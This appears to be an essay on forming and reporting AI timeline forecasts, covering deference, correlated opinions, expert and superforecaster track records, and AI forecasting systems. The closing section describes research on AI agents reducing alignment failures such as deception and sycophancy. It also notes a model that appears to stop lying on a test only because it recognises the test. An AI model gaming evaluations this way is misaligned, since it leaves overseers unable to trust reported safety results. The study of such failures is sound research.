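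The critic answered that an error of a factor of two in a probability rarely changes which grants are worth making. This is often true, but someone else in the discussion pointed out that it fails for probabilities near 100%. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%. The same arithmetic applies to timelines. Raising the probability that AGI arrives within five years from 50% to 95%, less than a factor of two, cuts a student's chance of finishing a new five-year doctorate before AGI from 50% to 5%, a factor of ten.

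Track records also favour people who defer. Published independent impressions tend to look more extreme than all-things-considered views, because the latter already include other people's opinions. A newcomer who trusts only forecasters with moderate, well-calibrated numbers may therefore end up deferring to people who mostly defer themselves.

Yudkowsky's record on timelines is mixed. The dates he first predicted were far too early, but his objection that Cotra's 2050 median was too late now looks better than the median does. There are too few such cases to calculate how much weight to give his views. It seems reasonable to read his arguments for what others may have missed, but to be wary of adopting his level of confidence.

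### Reasons other than accuracy

People may also want more from a timeline than accuracy. Nanda gave four reasons to form an inside view: truth, the health of the community's knowledge, motivation and the quality of one's research.

He was unconvinced by the first. He thought it wasn't hard to find people who were smarter than he was and had thought about a problem for longer, and he could average several of their views. He deferred a lot on big decisions because he expected that to be more accurate than relying on his own view. The 2023 dialogue weakens his case a little, because anyone who averages experts' views still has to choose which experts to include. But that doesn't mean a newcomer's own model would do better than a rough average of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's views.

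Nanda thought that improving the community's knowledge was a real reason to think independently, but worth at most about 5% of his effort. A person who thinks independently might be wrong more often than the experts and still notice something they had all missed. Independent thinking also limits information cascades. If Nanda works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters, Bob, who might have doubted Alice alone, may join in after seeing that two people believe it. Charlie then sees three people who believe it, although nobody since Alice has added any evidence.

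Motivation mattered most to him because he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he stressed that this varies a lot between people. Someone who gave up a good job because of another person's timeline may find it hard to carry on when that person moves the date back by five years, because they have no reasons of their own to think the work is still worthwhile.

Research quality is a different matter because a researcher makes many small choices that no outside expert can make for them. Nanda imagined ten good researchers who all believe different things. The most accurate view might give each a 10% chance of being right, but someone will get more done by fully adopting one researcher's views. Suppose a newcomer has ten months and needs at least six to produce anything useful in any of the ten areas. Spending a month on each produces nothing, while spending all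 ten months on one gives a 10% chance of useful work on the right problem. The newcomer should commit to one area while still believing there is a 90% chance it is the wrong one.

There are reasons besides accuracy to form your own view, but they are stronger for research directions than for timelines. For example, an engineer can build good tools for testing models while relying on someone else's timeline. Nanda thinks people can be excellent engineers or research assistants without an inside view, and that nobody should feel guilty about doing what more competent people recommend. He felt so much pressure to settle every question himself before graduating that he almost gave up on AI safety. He developed his own views gradually, over several internships and his first research job.

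Deferring makes it harder to become good at forecasting, because people discover errors in their own model by making predictions from it. Someone who adopts another person's predictions learns mostly about that person. When starting to learn a well-established subject, it usually works best to assume that the teacher is right and keep asking why. This advice is less clearly good for AI timelines, where the teachers disagree about the basics.

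### Counting one opinion many times

When many people defer, it becomes hard to tell how many independent opinions there are. Sam Clarke raised this problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). He suspected that only a small fraction of the people who stated a timeline had worked it out themselves. If people treat each other's views as independent when those views all come from the same ten or so people, they will be too sure of their dates and might think the question is more or less settled.

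Suppose a student starts by thinking AGI by 2035 is as likely as not, and doubles the odds each time an informed friend says they expect it. After hearing from five friends, the student puts the odds at 32 to one, or 97%. If all five got their view from the same forecaster, the student has heard only one opinion, and the odds should be two to one, or 67%.

In October 2022, Clarke ran an open survey asking EA Forum and LessWrong users whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own inside view, and Ajeya Cotra (Clarke, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below the four, or more. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second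 and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report together because their views depended on similar assumptions and arguments. A respondent who named all three people may therefore have been deferring to fewer than two independent opinions.

Deferring also makes people slower to update their timelines. Someone who got Cotra's 2050 median from a friend, who got it from her report, might have kept repeating it for some time after she gave it up in 2022.

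The respondents chose to take part and may not represent even the users of those forums. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight they gave each person. The line between deferring and having an inside view is vague, so two people who had each spent an afternoon reading Bio Anchors could reasonably have given different answers. Clarke was surprised by how many people named themselves, and suggested that people with inside views may have been keener to respond because it's cool to have one. A commenter added that even in an anonymous survey, people may not like to admit to themselves that they lack an inside view, so the results show whom people claim to defer to.

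A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much a crowd like this is worth. Suppose n people each estimate a date, their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If one person's error has variance s², the error of the average has variance s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent people would have variance s² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

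m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 91 people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 91 / (1 + 90 × 0.5) = 91 / 46, or about two. The 0.5 is an assumption, since Clarke didn't measure how correlated the respondents' errors were. The table gives the effective number for other correlations.

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
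| 91 | 91 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Adding more people soon helps very little, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between people's errors. Three people with a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5 independent opinions, which is more than 91 people with a correlation of 0.5. If one person is typically wrong by ten years, the average of 91 people would be wrong by about one year if their errors were independent, and by about seven if the correlation were 0.5.

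In practice, forecasts are more correlated within a cluster of forecasters than between clusters, so a careful person would look for disagreement between groups that use different methods. Of the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue, Cotra and Kokotajlo shared a framework, and Erdil gave it a 50% chance of being roughly right. If we treat Cotra and Kokotajlo as fully confident in the framework, giving each forecaster a third of the weight amounts to about 83% confidence in it (a third, plus a third, plus half of a third). Someone who also gives the framework a 50% chance should give Erdil more than a third of the weight.

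A widely copied view can still be right. If Cotra was the best forecaster in 2022, those who copied her had the best available date. But they would have been wrong to become more confident because dozens of people agreed with her, since those people had copied her too.

### Deferring without losing track

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks some deference is unavoidable because nobody can become an expert on most of the questions they care about. He also thinks deference does a lot of damage, and *Dangers of deference* (2022) lists many of the ways it does so.

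One risk of deferring is that a borrowed opinion comes without the details that produced it. A person who has only the date 2030 can't tell whether METR's finding that models failed to design a useful evaluation should change that date. They may also stop looking for new information, since they plan to defer regardless of what they find. Another risk is copying a belief that the expert never held. For example, if a well-known researcher drops out of a doctorate, followers may conclude that she expects AGI within a few years, when she left because she disliked the university. Experts may also express more confidence in public than they have, and followers then believe them.

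Deferring also causes problems for groups. If everyone plans for the same date, nobody prepares for any other date. Hype and fraud attract money more easily when funders rely on other people's opinions. All of these problems get worse if people choose whom to trust based on whom others already trust.

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose, and had an elaborate account of why it would help with AI. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had told people that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, because it seemed interesting, and because he knew maths. He thinks the community around Yudkowsky put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. If people had been open about deferring, others could have questioned Yudkowsky's reasons instead of facing what looked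 like broad agreement.

He thinks something similar has happened with timelines. When he wrote in November 2025, most resources for reducing the risk of extinction from AI were based on the presumption that AGI was less than a decade away. He thought this consensus was somewhat overconfident and also "somewhat unreal", because fewer people had their own reasons for it than it seemed. The AI Futures Project has since published new reasons for very early dates. These are relevant to whether the consensus was overconfident, but not to how many people had their own reasons for it.

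Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, disagreed in the comments about why people had deferred to Yudkowsky. He said he had pointed out obvious mistakes in Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, and that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that mastering any one of those questions would take at least a career, and that he certainly couldn't have done it as a young man starting out. Dai's argument has some force for full-time researchers, who have years to study the questions their work depends on, but much less for a civil servant or a doctor who needs a date for one decision.

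Commenters on *Dangers of deference* offered other ways to limit the harm. One suggested that people exploring new ideas should defer to others on what is worth investigating, then judge the matter for themselves. For example, if Kokotajlo says AI engineers will soon speed up research, they would read the evidence on that next, without changing their own timeline yet. Another preferred the term "delegating" beliefs, meaning actively choosing whom to trust on what. He thought this saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. On timelines, though, it isn't obvious who counts as mainstream.

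The choice between deferring and thinking for oneself is partly a false one. Nobody seriously recommends a completely independent timeline, which would mean ignoring every existing forecast, learning machine learning from scratch and building a new model of progress. "Defer to the experts" is also incomplete until someone says which experts. In March 2026, one writer who had struggled with this half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around that forecaster's date.

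Rolling the die is a bad method even for someone who knows nothing about AI. With the three forecasters from 2023, a third of the people who used it would plan for four years and another third for 40, although they all had the same evidence. An average would at least show them that the date was very uncertain. The writer eventually decided that long reflection on whom to trust had been a way of never forming a view, and that learning more about AI would be better. Understanding why experts expect a particular date makes it easier to choose among them and to notice when their reasons stop applying.

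Not everyone needs to study AI before deferring. Someone who will spend only ten hours on the subject might reasonably use most of them to compare forecasters, because ten hours of studying machine learning won't teach them enough to check a forecast. Spending most of the time comparing forecasters is much harder to justify for someone who will put in a thousand hours.

### Reporting a borrowed date

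Whatever mix of deference and independent judgment people use, they can tell others what it is. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* gives some sample answers. One speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. Another put their own numbers into Bio Anchors after half an hour's thought, and doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to, which is a good answer and probably a common one.

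In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen advises people to name their sources and to separate what they have added from what they have borrowed. If they have adjusted a probability because of other people's opinions, he says, they should also give the probability they had before. They should also say what would make them stop trusting the source, such as a visible error in an important argument. If someone challenges a date they have borrowed, he considers it respectable to answer that they haven't studied the matter and that the challenger should take it up with the forecaster.

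People can also look for a claim they can defend without deferring. Someone choosing a six-month course may not need to know whether AGI is more likely in 2032 or 2042 if the course would be worth taking either way.

A person who adopted Alexander's date in the summer of 2026 could have said, "My working median is 2034. I took it from Scott Alexander's June post, and he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, especially Eli Lifland. I haven't checked their model. After a few evenings with METR's data, my own guess would be nearer 2040, but I don't trust it much. If Lifland changes his mind, I'll need a new date." Anyone who heard this would have known to drop the 2034 date when Lifland changed his mind in November.

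## Whether machine learning experts forecast AI better

The evidence for deferring to the people who know the most machine learning is mixed. When AI specialists and generalist forecasters both made careful predictions about the next few years, the specialists underestimated progress less. But hundreds of machine learning researchers who answered a survey in 2022 did badly, and gave future dates for things AI had already done. Practice at forecasting and keeping up with recent results seem to matter at least as much as technical knowledge. Nobody has tested whether studying machine learning makes a person's forecasts more accurate.

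### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, made up of maths contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level.

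The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The MATH score came from Google's Minerva model and was published on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if it had appeared a day later.

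The forecasters underestimated progress in capability but overestimated it in robustness. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model still recognises images that someone has altered to fool it. That is only one robustness benchmark, but the result is a reason not to correct every AI forecast upward.

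Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He had been surprised by how much progress Hypermind predicted, especially a MATH score above 50% by 2025, and he thought he already expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from solving it. This evidence is anecdotal, since researchers hadn't registered any predictions.

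Experienced forecasters with an interest in AI were also surprised. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, later of the AI Futures Project, made his own MATH forecast and afterwards called it quite poor.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for the following June. Scores reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was similar but slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information. Steinhardt had said in advance that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining Minerva's mathematical training with Chinchilla's more efficient use of computing power would already give about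 74%.

That is probably the clearest example in these studies of technical knowledge improving a forecast. To make the argument, a forecaster had to know about both methods and judge that their gains would add up. But the second round covered only two questions, and it isn't clear how much machine learning the Metaculus users knew. Steinhardt was also already a machine learning expert in 2021, when he thought the forecasts were too optimistic. By 2022 he had seen a year of results and was writing out full probability distributions with his reasons. Those changes may have improved his forecasts more than anything he had learned about the technology.

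### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

The best direct comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote an analysis of the tournament with the institute, says that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records on short-range questions. The two groups made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other.

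By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
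|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so less. If the four questions were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected, and if they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three to one.

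The results on climate technology give a reason to doubt that the experts forecast AI better because they knew more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only in AI. Perhaps people tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and that optimism happened to be accurate in AI, but two fields are too few to tell.

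Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from following the news, which doesn't require years of study. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at around the time they were submitting forecasts. They had failed to predict Minerva's score, and some may not have had time to take it into account. The AI experts may have heard about it in time.

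The experts also seem to have been overconfident. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%, while he gave a 5% chance to a score above 97.5%. By August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 5% threshold on MATH, and a 30% chance on MMLU. For the superforecasters' thresholds, the chances were 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU.

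Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The largest gap between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, who took a separate survey and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

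Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between any two groups. Combining many forecasts therefore looks more important than choosing whether to trust experts or superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly. But even the median forecast did no better than extending the trend.

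### Surveys of machine learning researchers

Most headlines about what AI experts expect come from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 researchers replied (21% of those contacted), and in 2022 about 740 did (17%). The researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or beating the best human players at Angry Birds. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with what had happened by 2023.

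The 2016 group did very well. They dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only one of their 90% ranges was wrong, the one for beating the best humans at Angry Birds, which AI still couldn't do. They correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

The 2022 group forecast very poorly. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median dates and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% ranges. Three of the nine had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

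Most of the 2022 respondents were new, but they came from the same kind of population and answered the same questions. Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who always says "six years" will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first prediction will look much better than the second, though neither took more thought. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years, so the result was about halfway between.

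The researchers' answers were also inconsistent. When researchers in the 2016 survey were asked in what year AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images in a certain way, they answered 2020, but when they were asked for the chance by 2026, they also answered 50%. The survey's two questions about human-level AI gave medians of 2061 and 2138, an even wider gap than in the newest round. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

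A researcher who improves computer vision or teaches robots to assemble cars may never have thought carefully about when AI will do everything. That would explain why such people do badly in surveys while the experts in the 2022 tournament, who spent months on their forecasts and had an incentive to be accurate, did fairly well. Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion when he compared the opinions he heard in hallways with the numbers experts gave when they had a little money at stake. He also noted that experts who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than those who don't.

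Generalists find AI difficult too. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster whose work Alexander cites, compared Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, including 56 on AI, with a simple formula based on how often something had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on those about AI. AI might be unusually hard to predict, or Metaculus may just have harder questions about it or users who know more about other subjects.

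### Recent forecasts and the institute's expert panel

Forecasts made for 2025 were much better than those from 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, 73% of whom had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; skilled humans score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
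| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

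The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but missed badly on revenue. They could also give 80% intervals. These contained the result 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, which is almost perfect calibration, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Fewer than four in ten respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

These people knew far more about AI than most of the public, but Epoch AI didn't compare them with the 27% who had no experience in the field, so we can't tell from the survey whether experience helped. Some of their mistakes had little to do with machine learning. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average that the scoring rules seem to allow, and could have avoided this by reading the rules. Forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because some respondents expected AI companies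 to withhold high scores, since these might suggest that a model was dangerous.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, whose members answer monthly surveys on AI. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, so its median expert isn't the median machine learning researcher. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a 2026 report on the panel, the institute argued from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

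The panel's forecasts varied widely around the median. For the best score in 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median forecast was low, but a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60%. The institute hopes to find out who was most accurate on questions like this one and then see what those people believe about other topics. This would be useful if accuracy on one kind of question helps predict accuracy on another.

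The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of several scenarios for AI progress, when it had asked respondents to predict the result of a later vote on those scenarios. These quantities can differ, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording.

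### Confidence intervals that can't all be right

AI researcher Nicholas Carlini found that many people he talked to had very confident opinions about the future of AI, and he thought they would have been just as confident, and wrong, five years earlier. To test this kind of confidence, Carlini (2024) asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. The questions included whether people would be able to buy a robot that does laundry, how much the leading AI companies would be worth, and how likely a catastrophe caused by AI was. For quantities, he asked readers for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

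Three months later, it was too early to mark any answers right or wrong, but in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) Carlini concluded from their spread that his readers were probably overconfident.

Disagreement can reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known, because it limits how many people can be right. Suppose half of a group are 90% sure that the best AI will score between 40% and 60% on some test, and the other half are 90% sure that it will score between 70% and 90%. Whatever the score is, at least half of the group will be wrong. This check can't identify who is wrong, and it can't detect a mistake that the whole group shares. It also works for timelines. If one forecaster is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before 2032 and another is 90% sure that it won't, at least one of them is overconfident or very unlucky, and by 2032 we will know whose forecast was wrong.

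### From next year's benchmarks to the date of AGI

Even if AI experts are better at predicting benchmark scores a year or two ahead, they might be no better at timelines. Forecasting a timeline also requires judging what a benchmark score means for real work, which most short-range questions don't test. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who took part in the 2023 dialogue on timelines, could expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades, because Erdil puts much less weight on benchmarks as evidence of how close AGI is.

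Short-range results provide little evidence about this, as the 2025 survey shows. Respondents who expected AI to do every task better than human workers by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance. Since 90% of respondents expected this level of AI by 2040, the survey mostly compared people who expect AGI very soon with people who expect it fairly soon. It is little help in judging the forecasts of people who expect AGI in 2070.

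The 2022 tournament had a wider range of opinion, and the institute found almost no correlation there between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. That result concerns risks, not dates, but it counts against choosing long-range forecasters by their accuracy on near-term questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also says that skill at forecasting in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another, and that subject experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field.

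A few of the tournament's longer-term questions bear more directly on timelines. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. Questions like this can therefore provide much stronger evidence against forecasters who called an event nearly impossible than for them.

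### Correcting for past underestimation

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, but their record is more mixed than the surprises of 2022 suggest, so moving the current median earlier may not be a reliable correction. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a July 2021 check of 64 resolved AI questions. The check found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. A reader who corrected for that apparent bias in the summer of 2021 by predicting slower progress would have made the next year's forecasts even worse.

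Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Suppose forecasters expect a score to rise by 20 points and it rises by 40, so the next year they predict another 40. A reader who doubles that forecast because the last one was too low will expect 80, correcting for the same error twice.

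Forecasters have still underestimated progress, even after learning from earlier errors. Cotra's predictions for 2026 looked too conservative within weeks, and the 2025 forecasters predicted only half of the growth in revenue. It seems reasonable to give more probability to fast progress than a typical forecaster does, especially if the forecaster hasn't been tracking their own errors. A fixed correction would be a mistake, because the size and direction of the error can change.

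### Whether learning machine learning would help

All of these studies compare different people, and AI experts differ from superforecasters in more than technical knowledge. They hear about results sooner, have friends at AI companies, may be more excited about the field, and have spent more time thinking about its future. Someone who takes a machine learning course gains some of the knowledge but not necessarily any of the rest, and no study has measured how that affects their forecasts.

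A study could test this by having several hundred people with some forecasting practice predict a set of AI results. It would then randomly assign half to a technical course and half to spend the same number of hours reading AI news and reviewing their old forecasts. Both groups would then forecast new questions. Without the reading group, researchers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the course or from spending more time on AI. The questions would also need to cover many aspects of AI, since a single fast year for language models could make whichever group expected faster progress look more skilled.

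Steinhardt's own record is the closest available thing so far to a before-and-after comparison, and his technical knowledge wasn't what changed most. But his argument about Minerva and Chinchilla shows that someone with such knowledge can sometimes catch an error that a crowd of paid forecasters has missed. Catching that error required familiarity with two methods that were only a few months old, so a beginner's course might not be enough to catch a similar one.

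### AI systems that forecast

In 2026 AI systems became forecasters a person might defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which compares their predictions with those of superforecasters. Its questions come from data series on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09.

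The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated in October 2025 that language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and would match expert humans in around a year if that rate held. The following July the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on the questions from prediction markets. The market questions matter more because they often need judgement about one-off events, not just a lot of data.

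The human data in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them statistically, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The results are also more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Humans did slightly better in other contests. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, two humans finished ahead of the best AI system, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander concluded overall that the best humans and the best systems were too close to separate.

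Claims based on old questions deserve more suspicion because information about the answer can leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, since nobody could know the answer was no until 2040. ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

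The expert panel had forecast when AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a post by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The question is still open because AI has only matched the baseline, but all three dates now look late, and the superforecasters' looks closest. On this question, the superforecasters were the group with first-hand experience of the task. The institute's straight-line extrapolation did better than any of the three groups, much as simple trends had done in the tournament.

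Matching superforecasters in general isn't enough reason to take a timeline from one of these systems. Such a system may make the same mistakes about AI as superforecasters, who gave a 2.3% chance to the result at the maths olympiad. ForecastBench also can't score forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Alexander ran into this problem. He asked two of the systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty that slows down AI and uses cryptography to check what data centres are doing. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. A month earlier he had put the chance of a well-designed pause between the two countries at about 40%, though that didn't require any particular method of checking. He remained hopeful because he thought such a strange, long-range question was outside what the systems are good at, and because AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. The tournament partly supports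 his second reason. But people he agrees with had put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty, and he admitted it looked bad to reject the systems the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his worldview.

The systems are more useful for the parts of a timeline that resemble questions they have answered well, such as how much the largest AI companies will earn next year. One of them took five minutes and $8 to answer a question about the common cold, citing 212 sources. A person could use these systems to get short-range forecasts for several inputs in an afternoon, but would still have to decide what those inputs imply about when AGI will arrive.

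## What it takes to judge progress on alignment

People who follow timelines because they worry about alignment also need some idea of how well alignment research is going. This is harder to check than a forecast of a benchmark score, because no agreed test shows that a system is aligned. Splitting it into four questions makes it easier to judge. Knowing machine learning helps a lot with some of these questions and only a little with others.

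| Question | What ML knowledge contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reported result occur? | Reading the code, spotting leaked test data, repeating the experiment | Statistics, and attention to what the researchers compared |
| Does the measure capture the property claimed? | Knowing how models score well for the wrong reasons | A clear idea of what the property is |
| Will the result hold in more capable systems? | Knowing how the effects of training carry over between models | Arguments about systems nobody has built |
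| Does it lower the overall risk? | Knowing which failures the method could fix | A view of where the risk comes from and what companies and governments will do |

The answers can differ for the same result. A company might truthfully report that its model stopped lying on a test, even though the model had only learned to recognise the test.

### AI agents that do alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents could find ways to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), inventing facts, and helping with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

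For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then looked at its own score and the other agents' results and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions.

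The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

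According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method improved on the original model in all ten cases. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

### Whether the result occurred

The basic result looks fairly solid. The code and benchmarks are public and each training run is cheap, so other ML researchers can repeat most of the work. Independent checks matter because Chen did the work in an Anthropic programme, Kirchner works at the company, and the agents ran on its model.

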